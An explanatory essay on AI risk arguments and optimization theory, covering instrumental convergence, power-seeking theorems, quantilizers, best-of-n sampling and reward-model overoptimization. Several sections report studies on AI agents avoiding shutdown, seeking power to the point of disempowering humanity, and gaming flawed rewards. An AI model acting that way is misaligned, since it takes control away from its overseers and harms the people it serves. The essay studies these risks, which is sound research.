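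The rest of the argument needs premises about goals. *Optimization* opens with Richard Dawkins's remark that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. Whether this means that a machine indifferent to people would almost certainly kill them depends on the baseline, the set of possible worlds the machine picks from. Suppose it picks the world with the most paperclips out of a million, and the number of paperclips has no bearing on how good a world is for people. The machine scores about 20 bits, but people get, on average, what a random pick would have given them. That is an ordinary week if the worlds are ordinary ways in which next week might go, but if they are random arrangements of the Earth's atoms, nobody is alive in any of them. A target that leaves people out is therefore catastrophic only if the machine can rearrange nearly everything, or if reaching the target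 uses up things that people need.

### The premises about goals

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) summarized the argument as four theses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized the names of two of them a year earlier. One of these, the *orthogonality thesis*, is the claim that a mind can combine great ability with almost any goal. Yudkowsky argued that if a program can work out how many paperclips each possible action would lead to, someone only has to connect its answers to motors to get an agent that seeks paperclips. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one. A claim about "most targets" also means little without an account of how targets come about.

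The *complexity of value thesis* is that no short description captures what people value, so telling an AI to "just make humans happy" isn't enough. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrated this with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will forever enforce whichever moral theory it is given, exactly as stated. If the theory is that pleasure should be maximized, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. If the theory is that human suffering should be minimized, it painlessly kills everyone. If the theory is that desires should be satisfied, it may find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground than to satisfy the desires they already have. These cases are good evidence that the theories are incomplete as instructions, but weaker evidence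 about AI, because Muehlhauser and Helm stipulated that the genie is both immensely powerful and completely literal.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. It explains why the AI in the paperclip example would come into conflict with people, which the example itself leaves out. In Yudkowsky's words, the AI doesn't hate you, but "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky also used the idea in *Optimization*, but to detect optimizers rather than to warn about them. An explorer who found alien machinery with superb superconducting cables could tell that something had optimized it, even without knowing what the electricity was for.

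The remaining thesis is that an AI might improve itself very quickly, in what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Despite the four theses, Yudkowsky thought disaster could be avoided. He thought programmers could choose a self-improving AI's preferences and keep them stable, "in principle and in difficult practice", and that an enormous amount depended on whether they did so in time.

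### Could one system become that strong?

All this matters much less if no AI ever becomes far stronger than the people and other machines around it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one would in blog posts, mostly in November and December 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Whether such an AI would be harmful was a separate question. When Hanson seemed to call an innovation "unfriendly" if it let a single competitor dominate, Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than all others could be quite friendly, if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do.

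Yudkowsky saw the history of life as a series of optimizers that produced better designs while hardly changing themselves. Better cats, for example, did not make natural selection work any better. The rare exceptions, such as the invention of sex, sped up everything that came after. People likewise improve their tools and sciences with much the same brains as the first farmers had. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because each improvement would make it better at making further ones. Some people replied that each further step might require exponentially more rewriting. Yudkowsky answered that, under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, the later steps towards human intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones.

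Hanson tried to derive predictions from the idea that changes to the optimizer matter most. If they do, growth should have jumped most with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with everything else. He found little sign of this pattern. The three most recent jumps, which came with humans, farming and industry, were of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson added that the ability to change one's own design need not come with the wisdom to change it usefully.

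Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more energy a day. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new kind will replace the old and there will be fewer wolves, although natural selection has produced a better hunter. He wanted to measure "optimization velocity", for example by how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky responded that he needed a close fit to data only for precise forecasts, and that he was asking easier questions, such as whether self-improvement would happen to fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth transition.

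The wolf example is a fair objection to Hanson's test, but it leaves no measurement of optimization velocity that could settle the dispute. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. He warned that his definition of intelligence might not suit reasoning about an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. So the 2008 measure was not used in the step of the danger argument where a number would have helped most.

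Hanson's other case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what was coming earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. Engelbart's feedback loop was weak by that standard, because better software did not change his engineers' brains.

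Yudkowsky's 2013 report compared the feedback to a nuclear reaction, which grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons came out late, which slowed the reaction. With the same figure and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, this suggests that the delay before an improvement takes effect matters as much as its size. Building a chip factory takes years, while a program can rewrite code or rent more servers immediately.

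The report also described a "fizzle", in which the returns are only logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work yield 6.91 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting those 6.91 units raises the yield by less than 0.01, and further reinvestment hardly changes it. Yudkowsky argued against the fizzle but presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom took up the question of speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger argument to a much wider audience. He modelled the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as

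dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence grows. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, explains that O, "optimization power", is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and R, "recalcitrance", is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from programmers, the wider world or the AI itself. The formula looks like Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimization power divided by resources, but he uses "optimization power" in a different sense.

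If a thousand engineers spend a year on a design that fails, they supply a great deal of optimization power in Bostrom's sense, though the result may score close to zero bits on the 2008 measure. A lucky guess that produces an excellent design takes little optimization power in his sense but may score many bits. Yudkowsky had already used the phrase loosely for an input during the Hanson debate, when he proposed plotting "optimization power in" against "optimized product out". Bostrom's usage resembles that one, and his equation shares the vocabulary of the 2008 posts but doesn't use their measure.

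The equation gives explosive growth once the AI does most of the work on itself, a point Bostrom called "crossover". *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary project can be from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so it barely speeds up their work on the next improvement.

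Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed how much the growth of a system's intelligence depends on recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is I + 1, where the system contributes I and its programmers contribute 1. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the growth rate is 5.5 when I is 10 and about 500 when I is 1,000, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises with intelligence and equals I + 2, the growth rates for the same values of I are 0.92 and 0.999, and the rate never reaches 1. Recalcitrance might rise this way if a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one.

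Benthall was not quite right to say that Bostrom didn't mention this possibility. Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diet, drugs and genetic enhancement of people. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, quotes his warning that recalcitrance would rise as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. Bostrom also wrote that his equations were "intended for illustration only". The main disagreement is about the range just above human level, where Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall or stay low.

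Benthall argued that it would be high there for at least one essential ability, prediction. Once a system that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence calculates perfectly, it can't become more accurate that way. It also can't calculate faster than its hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way of choosing better starting assumptions. To improve further, it needs more data and better hardware, which it can't produce by thinking alone. But a limit only slows a system that is close to it, and a capable AI might well buy hardware or collect data. Benthall did not regard the argument as decisive either.

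*Superintelligence 6* is sceptical on other grounds. It argues that effort on individual projects often increases, yet none of them grows until it rivals the rest of the world. It also found surprisingly little relationship between public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, and several indicators of progress in the field. This doesn't show that AI would behave the same way, since AI might help design better AI, which solar panels can't do for solar panels. But it is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest in human-level AI would by itself carry a project to crossover.

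### Shared words and separate roots

Several well-known statements of the danger owe little or nothing to the 2008 measure. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", because surveys show that people associate intelligence with being careful, socially competent and not dishonest. Yudkowsky had similar worries about the word "intelligence", but Muehlhauser and Helm took their idea of optimization power, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, from Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and his book chapter, but not the posts on optimization. Deep Blue has very little optimization power in their sense but a lot by the 2008 formula, which ignores breadth.

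Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, published "The Basic AI Drives" in the proceedings of a March 2008 conference, three months before Yudkowsky's first post on the subject. He started from the economist's model of a rational agent and argued that AI systems with almost any goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence and most later accounts draw on this paper at least as much as on anything by Yudkowsky.

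Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is about systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power would do for them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the report's six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, that this will go as far as disempowering all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it. None of them depends on how improbable an outcome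 is. The systems are dangerous partly because they plan, and the 2008 definition deliberately left planning out.

The latest work to follow directly from the 2008 posts is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which puts Yudkowsky's earlier image of steering in everyday language. The book also gives a different argument for the claim about wrong targets. Developers now train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they don't directly choose what a system ends up pursuing. This argument is easier to investigate than a claim about most possible minds, because researchers can compare what developers trained for with what they got.

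### Do most goals favour power?

Thorstad argues for separating two claims that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines. The first is that some things, such as money, would help with most goals. The second is that agents with most goals would pursue those things. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The danger argument requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

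Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) made an early attempt to prove something of this kind. In their simplest model, the universe consists of regions filled with bits, which here are a raw material rather than a measure of optimization. A bit is 1 (useful), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). Turning a 1 into an X releases a unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s. Suppose it cares a little about the region where humans live, giving it a weight of 1, and gives another region a weight of 5. Each time the agent uses the energy from a 1 in the humans' region to create a 1 in the other, it loses one point and gains five, so it continues until it runs out of bits to convert.

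Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning. The result also depends on the weights. If designers give the humans' region the highest weight, the agent will bring in resources from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer is that human preferences are too complicated for a region full of 1s to satisfy. That may be true, but it restates the complexity of value thesis, which their theorems don't prove.

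Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) asked which situations let an agent do well under many different goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Rewards count for less the later they come, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards (with later rewards discounted), and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

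Turner and colleagues proved that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the possible futures from another, the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" refers to ways of swapping the rewards between states. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options tends to be optimal. For example, a very patient agent might choose between shutting down for good and entering a room where it can settle in one of two states. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of these, and entering the room is best in the other four.

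Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that the agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also found that agents with unknown goals may tend to keep their options open. Gallow pointed out that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

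Thorstad's best objection is an example he calls Dreamland. An engineer replaces shutdown with a large closed network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the room still has two, the best final state is in Dreamland for 98 percent of the ways to assign the rewards. If the number of states determines what most agents will do, then engineers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that any sensible agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of states no longer matters, and the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown was that it is only one state.

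The example shows that we can't treat the theorems as forecasts without knowing how an agent got its goals. It doesn't show that real agents will accept being shut down, and Thorstad doesn't say so. His other objections are similarly limited. He argues that the theorems ignore what designers would do, and that they assume agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reward schemes. A trained system may also end up optimizing something other than its reward, as the later section on mesa-optimizers discusses.

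Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, set out to save what is right in the idea. His agents maximize expected utility, and their utilities are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Whether capable systems have to be like this is a question for a later section. An agent's options are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. Tarsney compared four ways in which one position might give more power than another:

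| The more powerful position offers | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| all the options of the other, and more | is more likely to take it |
| options that go beyond the other's in every direction | is practically certain to take it |
| all the options of the other and more, after relabelling outcomes | is at least as likely to take it |
| options that go beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | is more likely to take it |

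This explains why survival is useful for most goals. If an agent is destroyed, the only outcome left is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information is useful for a similar reason, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its options in every direction.

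Real choices, though, usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the other nine with a chance of 1 in 12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, which guarantees a perfect outcome, while the second gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second position, which gives it a 25 percent chance of the perfect outcome instead of 11 percent. Which position random agents will tend to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

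The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than to have it, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Even absolute power need not hurt anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

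Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. It predicts much less in a world of many comparable agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. How much we can learn about AI from the theorems therefore depends largely on whether any single system could get that far ahead of the rest, which Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating in 2008.

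## Limiting how much a system optimizes

The danger argument is about strong optimizers with the wrong target. Since nobody knows how to write down exactly the right target, some researchers have looked for ways to make a system optimize less strongly. They want to avoid the effect described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Pupils with high test scores usually know their subject, but a school that does everything to raise scores may produce pupils who know little besides the test. The score is a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to measure. Proxies often fail at the extremes, so a system that stops short of the extremes might still achieve much of the benefit.

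### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule of this kind in 2015. Her *quantilizer* starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the best action the human might conceivably take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function leaves out the harm of a crash. A maximizer would cause a crash if that paid best, whereas a quantilizer would rarely do so if human traders hardly ever do.

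If γ(a) is the baseline probability of action a, and the cutoff falls exactly between two actions, each action in the best fraction gets the probability

Q(a) = γ(a) / q

and all other actions get zero. Every action the quantilizer might choose is therefore 1/q times as likely as before. Since KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which is the same for all these actions, it comes to log₂(1/q) bits. A bound on harm follows from the same ratio. Let c(a) be some harm, never negative, that the utility function leaves out. Then

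Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the baseline would cause. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is.

With q = 1/1000, the divergence is 9.97 bits. If a human's actions cause $5 of overlooked damage on average, the quantilizer's cause at most $5,000. A disaster with a baseline chance of one in a million has at most a one in a thousand chance under the quantilizer. But if one human action in a thousand is disastrous, the bound allows the chance of disaster to reach 100%, and it does if those actions also rank highest.

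If we apply the 2008 formula to this ranking of actions, any action the quantilizer picks scores at least 9.97 bits. The average is 11.41 bits if there are very many actions, because a random draw from the baseline scores 1.44 on average. For a quantilizer, the KL divergence therefore equals average optimization power minus the average score of a random draw. Taylor's baseline is part of the design, whereas Yudkowsky's was a guess about a world without the optimizer. The designer can therefore calculate the number of bits and cap it in advance, but still has to trust the baseline.

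MIRI presented quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that a satisficer could build a maximizer, because that is a good enough way to achieve most goals. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its baseline gives that action a tiny probability.

Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee to someone who knows only how much overlooked harm the baseline does on average. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed how much the guarantee depends on the overlooked effects being mostly harms. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a human's good and bad side effects may cancel out while the quantilizer keeps the actions with the bad ones and discards the rest, so only plain imitation has any guarantee.

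Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the trained agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learners at all three intended tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. They may have fallen short because a quantilizer trained on a limited number of demonstrations only approximates the ideal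 one.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. Ten independent choices with q = 1/1000 can make a particular sequence of actions 10³⁰ times as likely as before, so the guarantee gives no protection if harm comes from the combination. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes the harms are independent.

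### The best of sixteen answers

Language models provide a convenient baseline, because anyone can sample from them as often as they like. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program asks a model the same question n times, scores the answers, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The program, rather than the model itself, searches for a good answer. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommended best-of-n sampling as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

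Let p be the share of the model's answers that are at least as good as a given answer, so that p = 0.01 marks the top one percent. If there are no ties, best-of-16 makes an answer 16 × (1 − p)¹⁵ times as likely as before, because any of the 16 draws can produce it and the other 15 must be worse. The very best answers become 16 times as likely, those at the edge of the top tenth 3.3 times, and a middling answer about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithms of these factors over the answers that win gives

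KL = log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) × log₂ e

which for n = 16 is 4 − 1.35, or 2.65 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For language models it is nearly exact, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), because each single answer is so improbable.

On the 2008 measure, the winning answer's average score is

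(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2

or 4.88 bits for n = 16. This is 2.23 bits more than the KL divergence. Of this gap, 1.44 bits is simply the score of chance, since a single random answer has a divergence of zero. The other 0.79 bits arise because best-of-16 favours the very best answers over the merely good ones, which raises the 2008 score more than it raises the divergence. A quantilizer with the same divergence would treat the top 16 percent alike and score less.

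| Method | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence | Average 2008 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | none | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Quantilizer, top 16% | 6.3 times | 2.65 bits | 4.09 bits |
| Best of 16 | 16 times | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits |
| Quantilizer, top 1/16 | 16 times | 4 bits | 5.44 bits |

The better method therefore depends on what one wants to cap. The bound on harm comes from the second column, so best-of-16 and the quantilizer with q = 1/16 have the same guarantee, but the quantilizer gets a higher average score. For a fixed divergence, best-of-16 does better.

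Either way, each further bit of optimization takes about twice as many samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that calls the gain "bits of optimization power", concludes that a larger model would usually be a better use of resources. It also argues that a quantilizer is as safe as its baseline only when it is hardly more powerful than that baseline, and that strong selection may turn up answers no decent human would give. A reader replied that the fair comparison is with systems that don't start from human behaviour. Training a model to act as a quantilizer directly could avoid the extra sampling, but in a comment on a Forethought newsletter about risk-averse AI, one of the newsletter's authors said that how to do this is an open problem.

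### Pushing a learned reward too far

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimizes such a proxy for human preferences too hard. Asking people to judge all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its judgements the "gold" standard and used them to produce 100,000 comparisons for training smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

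The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaked under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model started with a better gold score, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

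These experiments used KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization, and they exposed a weakness in that measure. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Any change to a model's answers adds to the divergence, even if it doesn't affect the reward, so Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare methods. Garrabrant's idea of counting only the smallest disturbance that would do equally well would remove this extra divergence.

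Gao and colleagues explained the fall using a classification of Goodhart effects that Garrabrant had published with David Manheim in 2018. In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the true value plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky errors. If value and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points better. The true value still rises with the proxy, so this effect can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the *extremal* kind, in which optimization leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Longer answers may have been better in that data, but at some point additional length stops helping. The *causal* kind would occur if length and quality went together only because informative answers tend to have both, since padding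 an answer then wouldn't improve it. In the *adversarial* kind, the system deliberately manipulates the proxy. The models of 2022 couldn't do this, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

In their discussion, they describe "optimization power" as divided between true value and error in proportion to how much each varies. They use the term more loosely than Yudkowsky does, to mean something closer to effort than to the rarity of a result. They cite Taylor's paper but not the 2008 posts. Their formula for the divergence of best-of-n comes from earlier work on training models to summarize text.

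The reassuring result about random error also requires that huge errors be very rare. Suppose training moves one percent of a model's probability onto answers that it originally gave one time in a million. The KL divergence is only 0.12 bits. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the proxy overrates even the most overrated millionth of answers by only about 5 points, so the average proxy score rises by about 0.05. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the proxy might overrate those answers by 10,000 points. The average proxy score then rises by 100 points, though the answers need not be any better. A small KL budget therefore does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. A quantilizer with q = 1/1000 would do better here, despite its larger divergence, because it makes no answer more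 than 1,000 times as likely. The training in this example made some answers 10,000 times as likely.

### Later results

Newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, with GPT-4 judging quality, that these methods still have the overoptimization problem and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them too.

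*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explained the early part of the curve. If the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average by more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms. Doubling this limit requires quadrupling the divergence. For best-of-16, the limit is 1.92σ, and even selecting with a perfect judge would raise the average by 1.77σ.

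They also proved that a second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Beyond a certain divergence, which grows with the logarithm of M, more optimization can't help because the data don't contain enough information about which answers are better. If the highest achievable gain is proportional to √(log M), as they propose, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40 percent.

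In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The proposed curve fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest proxy, it was hardly distinguishable from growth in proportion to log M, which fitted slightly better when the comparisons contained random mistakes. The proposed curve's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The theory predicts that the gain levels off but doesn't explain why it would then fall. Aouad and colleagues cite neither Taylor nor the 2008 posts. They trace the square root to statistical work on the bias that arises when researchers select which results to report, so they reached a similar quantity from a separate line of research.

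In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asked when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth started from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy ignores some of the things people value. Suppose a world's value is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, an optimizer can first raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and it ends with 4.25 units of happiness, no beauty and a lower total than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a maximizer in such a model always drives everything the proxy ignores to its minimum.

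This need not be a disaster. Starting from 2 units of each, the same optimizer raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore added the condition that at least one ignored thing is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Under that condition, maximizing the proxy does end in a loss. Much of this conclusion is already contained in the condition, but the condition is plausible for things like beauty or the originality of research. The result also assumes that the optimizer reaches the maximum and controls everything that matters. The paper uses "optimization power" only as the label on a graph's axis and doesn't cite the 2008 posts.

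As one remedy, Neth considers stopping the AI as soon as things get worse, improving the proxy and starting again. But people use a proxy because the true value is hard to measure, so they might not notice the decline in time. The AI would also have to let them switch it off. A quantilizer's cap doesn't depend on people noticing a decline or being able to switch the AI off, because the designer sets it beforehand, but it does require a baseline that is already safe.

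## Optimization as a tendency of a whole system

Yudkowsky's formula and Taylor's quantilizer both start from a baseline distribution. In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of optimization that seems not to need one, because it is based on how a system moves rather than on how improbable its final state is. The *configuration space* contains every state the system could be in. The *basin of attraction* is a part of that space, and the *target set* is a smaller part of the basin. An *optimizing system* tends to move from anywhere in the basin to the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

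Flint's first example was a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to bring its square closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, the guess returns to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint took the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but the step size in his code makes it much smaller. After a change to −5 the program settles on −1.414, and after a change to 100 each correction overshoots by more than the last. This fits his general remark that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its old target.

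### A ball, a robot and a tree

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too. The basin is the whole valley, the target set is the bottom, and the ball rolls there even if someone pushes it partway up the slope. A wall across the slope would stop it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall. The system with the robot copes with more kinds of disturbance, and Flint regarded it as optimizing more strongly. It also has a new weakness, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top.

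Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because if someone nudges one of them, they will come to rest in different places. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

One of Flint's examples was a tree in a sealed space with soil and air. It grows from a seed or sapling towards its full size. It can end up in many shapes, but these are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. If someone cuts off a branch, or even cuts through the trunk, the tree grows back. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because each cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't what makes this tree grow.

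Flint compared optimizing systems in three respects. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
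|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | withstands pushes | low | low |
| Ball, valley and robot | withstands pushes and obstacles, but not damage to the robot | high | high, by changing a few memory cells |
| Tree | withstands cutting and moved soil | low | intermediate, by changing the DNA in every cell |

Retargetability comes closest to what people mean by having a goal, because one can change the robot's target without changing its skills. A commenter noted that retargeting a system depends on where one intervenes. One can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial or making its sensor read too low, but hardly by interfering with the heater.

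Flint cited *Measuring Optimization Power* and described two differences. Yudkowsky looked at a part of the world that a mind had already worked on, while Flint did not assume that the mind is separable from the world. Yudkowsky also asked how improbable the result was, while Flint asked whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance. The lottery winner with 23 bits of optimization power is not an optimizer under Flint's definition, because she would have lost if the balls had fallen slightly differently. Yudkowsky had also required recovery from disturbances in his 2008 comment, but he left this condition out of his formula.

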